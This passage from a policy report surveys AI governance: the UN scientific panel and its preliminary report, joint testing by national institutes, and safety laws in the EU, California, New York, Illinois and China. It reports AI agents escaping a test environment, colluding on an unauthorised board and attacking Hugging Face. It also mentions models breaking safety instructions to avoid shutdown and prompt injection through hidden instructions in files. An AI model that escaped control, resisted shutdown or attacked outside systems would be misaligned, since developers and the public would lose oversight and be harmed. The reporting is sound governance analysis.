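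The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and others discuss the panel's report. It alternates between Geneva and New York, and its co-chairs write a summary. The co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities only after the second meeting, in 2027, and these understandings will only feed into further talks.

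### The vote of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

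The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, argued that the panel far exceeded the UN's authority and expertise. She said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and she objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members. She also urged the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying "to regulate or stifle" new technology, according to the meeting record, the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

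The panel cannot regulate anything, so the complaint about regulation does not apply to it. The complaint applies slightly better to the Global Dialogue, because governments could use those meetings to prepare rules. The complaint about selection is stronger. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly then voted on the resulting list of forty as a whole, so a government could not reject one member without rejecting the rest. Ukraine abstained because it considered the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, closely linked to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

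Britain supported the appointments but asked the panel to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence, writing reports and handling disagreements. Doing so would answer part of the American objection without changing the membership.

### Forty authors and six weeks

The members come from 37 countries and include physicists, doctors, economists, lawyers and a philosopher as well as computer scientists. Each member chose one of seven working groups, on subjects ranging from the science of AI to child safety, and could also read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. The whole panel met online every week and once in person, in Madrid in April, where it formed a smaller group to make urgent editorial decisions. Bengio described the process to the Assembly in June, in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

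The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa told a United Nations press conference that the members had written it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. They had no time for the rounds of outside review that an IPCC report goes through. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel might set up a way to consult other experts for the full report in 2027.

The members aimed for consensus. Ressa said that this pulled the text towards the centre, because contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and she described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A government can therefore treat the warnings as fairly cautious. The report is less useful as a record of disagreement, which the panel also has a mandate to document. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states that no member necessarily endorses every point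 but doesn't identify the disputed ones, so it would be hard for a reader to tell whether a minority considered a danger overstated or understated.

### Findings on evaluation

The panel's central finding is that AI abilities are improving faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On a test of doctoral-level science, the best models score around 95 per cent, up from 36 per cent in 2023. Once several models score near the maximum, a test can no longer show which is more capable. A model may also score high only because its training text contained the answers.

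The panel favours tests in which a model has to complete a task in a working environment, such as a simulated computer network. These tests are harder to memorise but expensive to build, and few organisations have invested enough in them. Testers should also examine the whole system that people will use, including its tools, surroundings and users, because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with access to a company's servers. After release, developers should keep measuring how the system behaves. There is not yet an agreed way to do this that protects users' privacy, and the developer of a model that anyone can download may not see how people use it.

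Developers largely design the tests of their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is routine. One promising method is to look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but outsiders can try it on a private model only if the developer gives them deeper access than most now receive. Better science would not solve that problem unless developers were willing or required to disclose more.

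### Findings on control

The panel calls the spread of AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision, a "step change" for governance. It found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory experiments, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the rest. One passage supports the claim that models lie and cheat to avoid shutdown by citing a 2024 survey of AI deception, which is older than most experiments on current agents. The panel also uses results on AI research tasks that it admits are out of date. In those tests, agents did better than human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The panel treats these results as a minimum because models have since improved.

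Attackers can also turn agents against their owners. By hiding instructions in documents or code that coding agents read, attackers got widely used agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. The average rate would be lower, but the result shows why a developer cannot base the case for an agent's safety on the model's behaviour alone.

Many companies answer such worries by promising that a person will stay in charge. The panel found that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement that specifies when a person must step in and whether an action can be undone. Adding a reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically help. People are most useful where a decision is uncertain, depends heavily on context or involves an ethical judgement. British offshore operators had to state performance standards in their safety cases, but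 developers that rely on people to supervise an agent have no comparable standard to meet.

### Untested governance

Over 40 types of AI governance instrument already exist, from laws and technical standards to companies' ethical codes. The panel found them fragmented and concentrated at the level of individual companies. Some have no way to measure their results, and others measure only inputs. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed their own risk thresholds, but no one outside these companies verifies the thresholds in a standard way.

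The panel found very little evidence on whether the instruments work, which is different from finding that they fail. A safety framework may have prevented an accident that researchers cannot observe because it never happened. The panel plans a separate brief on how well governance instruments work, which could be more useful to legislators than another list of them.

The panel also could not say how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. Studies indicate that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, but the size of the risk and the conditions under which it would materialise remain poorly understood. The panel did not cover the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

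The co-chairs insist that they make no recommendations. When a reporter asked why they had not proposed an international body to check models before release, Bengio replied that such advice would politicise the panel and damage its scientific work. He cited the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as a warning. The panel's text is less strict. It states that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It also describes a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists as "one promising option", which will not reassure the Americans, since the UN created the panel.

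### Geneva and after

Some governments wanted more guidance than the panel could give. At the June briefing, Uruguay, speaking for China and a large group of developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", especially for poorer countries. The European Union asked how a panel that may not prescribe policy would speak up when the evidence clearly showed that action was needed. It also asked how the panel would manage conflicts of interest when many members had ties to technology companies or national research institutes, and how it would keep those organisations out of its deliberations.

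The panel wrote its report for the first Global Dialogue, which the UN scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. Ressa said at the launch that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", but the resolution did not give the meeting that role. The resolution provides for a presentation, thematic discussions and a co-chairs' summary, with no government vote to accept or reject the panel's findings.

One Chinese academic commentary, from Fudan University, was published on the day the Dialogue was due to open. It praises the report for placing developing countries at the centre and for treating both benefits and risks. It also argues that companies' assessments of their own models are "far from enough" once agents act in the real world, and calls for independent assessment and common channels for reporting incidents. Many Western safety researchers want similar measures, which suggests that the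 panel can give scientists in rival countries common ground even where their governments disagree.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will publish briefs on emerging or fast-moving issues and a further annual report for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. The panel has named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as possible subjects for the briefs. The European Union suggested nine of its own, including cybersecurity and malicious use by private groups.

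### The two panels compared

The Safety Report is quicker to respond than the UN panel. Bengio's team produced its interim version six months after the Bletchley summit, while the UN panel's first report came almost three years after the UN created its advisory body. Most of that time was spent on negotiation and selection, and once the UN members started, they wrote faster than Bengio's team had.

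Neither schedule suits the technology very well. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over a year that means growth by a factor of

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 to 2^(12/4) = 8

If the trend holds, a yearly report will, just before the next one appears, describe systems that handle tasks only a third to an eighth as long as those current systems can handle. Short updates reduce this delay, and the Safety Report has already used them. The UN panel also has the power to issue them.

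Both panels have protected their text from governments, though in different ways. Britain still chose the chair of the Safety Report and supports its staff. The UN panel answers to no single government, but nearly all governments had a say in creating it, and its members were appointed through a political process. Company influence is a further risk for both panels, since many of the world's experts on frontier AI work for the companies or depend on their funding.

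The panels are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for some of its main points. One of these points is the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may have to act before the evidence is clear or else wait until it is too late. Governments should not count agreement between the two panels as two separate confirmations.

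The UN panel has a much broader scope, which includes farming, schools, human rights and the thousands of languages that AI models handle badly, and it considers benefits as well as dangers. Machine translation into Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry may find such errors more pressing than a model's ability to hide its goals. But the panel's preliminary report covers all this in fewer than 60 pages, while the 2026 Safety Report has more than 200 on a narrower range of risks, so a regulator of frontier AI will find more to use in the Safety Report.

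Neither panel has a right to see unpublished company evidence. The UN panel reviewed existing research and did not repeat it, so the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, went too far when he described the realities set out in its preliminary report as "independently verified" in a press release (United Nations, 2026). Ressa acknowledged at the launch that outsiders get only what developers choose to share about how their systems behave in use. The panels can judge whether published studies agree, but not whether a company has withheld its worst results.

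The UN panel has wider political support, with 117 votes behind it. The Safety Report has the support of a smaller group of governments, including several with their own AI institutes. Neither now has the support of the United States, which has more direct legal power over the leading developers than any other country. American scientists still take part, and two sit on the UN panel.

### Effects on decisions

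The Safety Report has had some influence. Ministers at the Seoul summit welcomed the interim version in May 2024. The first *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities that scientists from many countries agreed in 2025, took the Safety Report as its starting point. In the same year, an expert group advising California's governor cited the Safety Report, and the state's frontier AI law mentions that group's work in its findings. This is the report's closest connection to a binding rule, but it is a weak one, because the group used many other sources and California's legislators were already debating AI safety before the first full edition came out.

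Governments and companies negotiated the Seoul promises on safety frameworks alongside the interim report, so the timing does little to show that the report led to them. No public evidence shows that a developer delayed or changed a model because of either panel. Developers adopted the precautionary safeguards of 2025 on the basis of their own tests and policies.

No law or release decision can yet be traced to the UN panel, which is unsurprising so soon after its preliminary report. Any influence may be hard to see. For example, a ministry without AI specialists might use the report to write its first strategy and never cite it.

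### Joint testing by national institutes

Testing models together gives governments a third way to produce shared evidence. Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. In November 2024 institutes and government offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco. China is not a member. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. By then the British and American institutes had also dropped "safety" from their names.

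The network's first joint exercise, in 2024, tested Llama 3.1, a model Meta had published for download. The institutes mainly wanted to learn whether they would get the same results from the same tests, and small differences in set-up turned out to affect the results. A second exercise tested two downloadable models in ten languages. A third, in 2025, tested agents, and Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information while Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

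Such exercises let institutes investigate why their test results differ. The British and American institutes both examined OpenAI's model o1 before its full release in December 2024. The American institute found that o1 solved more hacking tasks than the best model it was compared with, while the British institute, using a different set of tasks, found that it solved fewer. A panel that reads both results afterwards can only report the discrepancy, but the institutes can exchange tasks and run them again to find the cause.

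Joint work on published models is fairly easy because nobody has a secret to protect. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, judges what the two institutes should share with the rest of the network by whether the information belongs to a company and whether a leak would help a rival or a criminal. On these criteria, the institutes should share testing standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident by default. Detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities, and test results for models already on sale, need case-by-case decisions. Pre-release test results and access to unreleased models should stay out of the network, although an institute might share some of them with a trusted ally.

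Thurnherr's reasoning reflects the institutes' weak position. If they depend on voluntary access, a company may stop cooperating when they share its secrets too widely. But the rule would keep the most useful evidence from most members until the model was on sale. Kenya's representatives, for example, could help design a test but not learn how a new American model performed on it until Kenyans had begun using the model.

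Too much coordination also risks what Thurnherr calls a research "monoculture", in which every institute uses the same methods and therefore misses the same problems. For example, a single shared set of tasks would have hidden the disagreement in the o1 results.

The panels depend on this work. The UN panel, for example, cites a study by AISI researchers of how well agents carry out multi-step cyberattacks. Better joint tests would therefore give both panels better evidence. But the network cannot approve or block a model, and its members see unreleased models only where a developer agrees or a national law requires it.

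## Laws that require developers to document safety, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, some governments have stopped relying on developers to provide this evidence voluntarily. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of frontier AI to document how they manage catastrophic risks, and to publish the documents or give them to an authority. None of these laws requires an authority to accept the evidence before a model is released, so none creates a mandatory safety case. The European rules come closest, because they lead developers to argue in writing that a particular model is safe enough.

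### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes special duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or number of users make it comparably risky.

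The threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross it in the following months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Without an update, the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, will have many more models to oversee.

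Developers must test covered models, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025. For models released before that date, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

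The Act states all this in a few lines. The detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission, especially in its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a developer that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the Act (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

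### Frameworks and Model Reports

A signatory first writes a safety framework that covers all its models with systemic risk. The framework must address at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory defines measurable risk tiers, based mostly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards it will apply at each tier. At least one tier must be beyond what current models can do. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, which should give officials time to prepare.

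The framework must also list the points during development, such as a set amount of training computation, at which the developer will run lighter tests, and identify who in the company is responsible for each kind of risk. METR (2025) turned these requirements into an outline that companies can fill in. The outline includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, safety margins, and a log of changes to the framework.

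The developer must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before that model goes on sale. The AI Office gets the complete text within five business days.

The second document is the Model Report, which covers a single model. It describes how the model works and behaves, how people use it and how the developer expects them to use it. It also lists the tests, their results and the safeguards, and includes any reports by outside evaluators. The Code requires signatories to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The AI Act itself does not require this, so a developer that did not sign the Code can more easily go without them.

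Model Reports go out of date, as Anthropic's pilot report did, so a signatory must update its report when it has grounds to think the report's reasoning no longer holds. With a few exceptions, it must also update reports on its most capable models at least every six months. When a planned change, such as giving the model new tools, would require an update, the signatory must finish the update before making the change.

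### How a signatory justifies the remaining risk

The developer lists the model's systemic risks and develops scenarios for each. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with the tiers in its framework, leaving a margin for abilities the tests missed, later improvements, and safeguards that users might bypass.

In a hypothetical example, a developer requires extra safeguards for a model once novices using it can plan 40 per cent of a set of dangerous laboratory procedures. In tests, they manage 30 per cent. If the testers think better prompts could add 15 percentage points, the developer has to allow for 45 per cent, so the model needs the extra safeguards.

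A signatory may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it, or add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Model Report must give detailed reasons for accepting the risks and state the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must also describe how the company reached its decision and whether outsiders had any say.

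This is very nearly a safety case, including the limits within which the argument holds. The Code also puts some of the burden of proof on the developer, because signatories often have to manage risk with at least state-of-the-art methods unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with simpler ones.

But HSE published its own limits on the risk of death, whereas the Code lets each developer choose its risk tiers and explain why they are appropriate. A company with a high tolerance for risk could therefore write a consistent Model Report for a dangerous model. The AI Office also does not have to accept the report before the model is released. A signatory must submit it by the day of release, so the model can be on sale before any official has read it. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if it immediately sends its reasons for releasing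 the model.

### The AI Office and the EU's scientific panel

The AI Office gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer has complied, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give access, which may include the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

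Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of global annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. A company with €20 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to €600 million. Withholding information or refusing access to a model can also lead to a fine.

With these powers, the AI Office could do after a model's release much of what HSE could do before a platform started work, but the burden of proof would be on the regulator instead of the company. To order new safeguards based on its own evaluation, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. If the tests are inconclusive about a dangerous ability, the model stays on the market. The Commission could instead treat a poor risk assessment as a breach of the Act in itself, and would then have to show only that the developer's work was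 inadequate.

The AI Act also set up a scientific panel, separate from the UN's. The Commission chooses up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI developers and declare their interests publicly. The panel advises the AI Office on how to test models and which ones carry systemic risk.

The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing a board of national representatives, the Commission may respond by using its powers to demand documents or test the model, but it is not required to.

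Neither the UN panel nor Bengio's writers have a power comparable to the EU panel's alerts. The EU panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer when it needs that information for its work, which gives it indirect access to unpublished evidence. But the Commission controls every step after an alert, and it also wants AI companies to invest in Europe.

### California's SB 53

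California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, calls it the first American state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

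A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches a threshold, how it protects its models from theft and how it responds to incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The law does not specify what standards a framework must meet (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

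When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law also requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally and to send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

A late amendment to the bill made these summaries confidential, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The analysis also lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protection, and exempted false statements about risk that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

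Another amendment narrowed the list of incidents that a company must report. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In the final text, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls counts separately, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company could therefore argue that it need not report that its model broke into another firm's servers if nobody was hurt.

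SB 53 requires much less of what a safety case would contain than the EU Code does. The framework is a general policy, and the report on each model summarises tests but does not have to argue that the model is acceptably safe. No official reviews either document before release. The state mainly enforces the developer's own promises, since the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework.

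This gives a company a reason to promise little or to promise vaguely. A company can also withdraw a promise. SB 53 requires a developer that changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't require the reasons to be good. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause, as it did in February 2026, without that by itself violating SB 53.

Supporters answer that nobody yet knows what a detailed rulebook should contain. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, a Washington research institute that usually favours light regulation, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Published frameworks at least let outsiders see and compare what companies have promised.

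### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a stronger bill than California's SB 53. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been the closest any of these states came to a legal test of whether a model was safe enough. Amendments removed this rule, and most of the final text resembled SB 53.

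New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must "describe in detail" how they will test for catastrophic risks and what safeguards they will use, according to Zhang and colleagues. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

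Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, has the same basic structure of published frameworks, risk assessments and safeguards, but it also requires developers to use outside evaluators. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026, shows that this requirement has been contentious. It was removed from New York's bill after fierce opposition. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, so both states now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

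Bills with heavier duties have generally failed. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed obligations on companies that rent out computing power. CSIS concludes that the laws that passed mostly mirror what the leading companies were already doing. That made them easier to pass, and it means compliance alone may change little.

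The state laws could also be short-lived. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order generally can't override a state law without Congress, but Congress could replace all three with a federal law.

### Who checks the companies

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, both on auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems and models comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who authored AB 1405, said industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

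A register makes it easier to find a competent auditor, but auditors still have reasons to be lenient. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies to keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported his remark in November, when a panel of experts advising Newsom recommended further legislation. The panel wanted the state to license auditors, be able to revoke their licences and consider assigning them to companies itself. It also wanted to make independent testing compulsory and cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 48 hours.

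If Illinois's evaluators depend on developers for their next contract, the state may get no better scrutiny than the Nimrod's independent adviser provided.

### China's approvals and voluntary frameworks

Unlike the Western laws, China's rules make companies pass an official check before release. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must first register it and pass a security assessment. The company has to show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects people's rights. A national standard from April 2025, which is formally only a recommendation, turns these aims into tests that cover 31 categories of risk.

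The assessments mainly concern content. Zhang and colleagues find that the assessments do little to prevent catastrophes, but argue that officials could extend the same procedure to dangerous abilities. They recommend that China require tests for catastrophic risk and make developers maintain safety frameworks.

For now, such frameworks are voluntary. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework for other developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as unacceptable levels of risk in areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. The developer judges for itself whether its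 model has crossed a line.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, promising to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and gained five more signatories. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results.

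China has an authority that can stop a model's release, but it mostly reviews what the model says. European and American officials receive documents about catastrophic risk but don't have to approve them. Officials who check a model's answers about politics would need quite different skills to judge whether it could help someone make a virus.

### How developers' frameworks score

Laws on both sides of the Atlantic now rely on companies' frameworks, so it matters what companies promise in them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and published a quotation, a reason and a suggested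 improvement for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion, so the median company could triple its score without devising any new commitments.

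| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with the best commitment on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance inside the company | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies can borrow methods that banks and airlines have used for years. It is narrowest for risk analysis, where even the best practice scores only 39 per cent. Companies may do badly at it partly because nobody knows how to do it well.

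All twelve scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on plans to look for previously unknown risks. Seven had no role for internal audit. For important steps such as a pause in development, most companies wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate".

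This wording is a problem for SB 53 in particular. The Attorney General can act when a developer violates its framework, but a company that promised only to consider a pause has kept its promise once it has considered one. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The EU Code has less of this problem because it prescribes what a framework must contain.

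The percentages measure whether a company wrote a commitment down, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it, so a careful company with a brief framework would score badly. The criteria follow a scheme that Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, helped develop, and other experts might weight them differently. The study came out before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has improved anything.

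### The first year of SB 53

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published a long guide to implementing the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the results, and then checks what they claim. On this view, the law's main purpose is to find out what rules would be worth having, so it shouldn't be judged by whether it stops dangerous releases.

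Research on California's law finds that the state's means of checking developers' safety claims are still underdeveloped. California needs more capacity to evaluate models and has to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It must also prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Officials still have to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and which incident reports deserve attention first. New York and Illinois have followed California's example, so these decisions will probably influence other states.

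Ziosi and colleagues have been closely involved in the subject, which is a strength but also a reason for some caution. The approach comes from an earlier report to Newsom that some of them helped write. One of the thirteen authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

The most prominent enforcement action so far rests on older laws. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, from inside what should have been a closed test environment. In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack,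 and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. SB 53 penalises a similar breach, failing to follow a published framework, but an internal policy is not necessarily part of that framework. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the state had to investigate to learn even the rough number of incidents.

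OpenAI disputes this account. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the lawsuit singled it out for something every major AI lab had found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

### Models that stay inside the company

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in tests, and European law may not cover models at that stage. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argued in 2026 that the AI Act's duties generally exclude internal research models and testing before a model goes on the market. If so, a dangerous incident in a company's test environment could happen without breaching the Act. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to manage certain risks, would not help much either, because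 an internal model is not part of the service it regulates.

Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act's duties for general-purpose models can apply to a model that only the developer's own staff use. He works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system for one's own use in the Union. A developer that builds a coding agent on an unreleased model and gives it to its engineers in Paris has therefore arguably put that agent into service. The Act's preamble adds that when a developer builds its own model into a system that it puts into service, the model counts as placed on the market, so the duties would apply.

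The best reply comes from the same passage of the preamble, which exempts a developer's own model when the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and when nobody's rights are affected. It is debatable whether an agent that helps build the next commercial model is "essential" to a product. A company could also object that its engineers work in California, outside the Union. Pistillo considers whether the Act might apply anyway if people in the Union use what the system produces.

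The Act also exempts AI developed and used for the sole purpose of scientific research. An AI company might claim this exemption for a model that automates its research. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow, because a general-purpose model has many uses and the Act treats research aimed at a product differently from scientific research. He points to a similar distinction in the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats improving a production process as product research. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small laboratory experiment with a model but not a large effort to build the next product.

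The gap is smaller for a model that the developer intends to sell. Signatories of the Code must assess the model's risks throughout its life, including during development, and must state in the Model Report whether they have used it to build or test other models. But the AI Office may not receive that report until the day of release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public, and a company can use a model for years without selling it.

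Even Pistillo accepts that the Act arguably does not cover research and testing done before a company uses a model internally. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could therefore fall outside the EU's rules on either reading if the model was still experimental. SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, but there too the developer assesses the risk itself, and the state receives only a summary.

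## Safety cases for training runs after the incidents of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

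Months earlier, two employees had warned OpenAI's top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to come out on time. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems.

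### Harm before release

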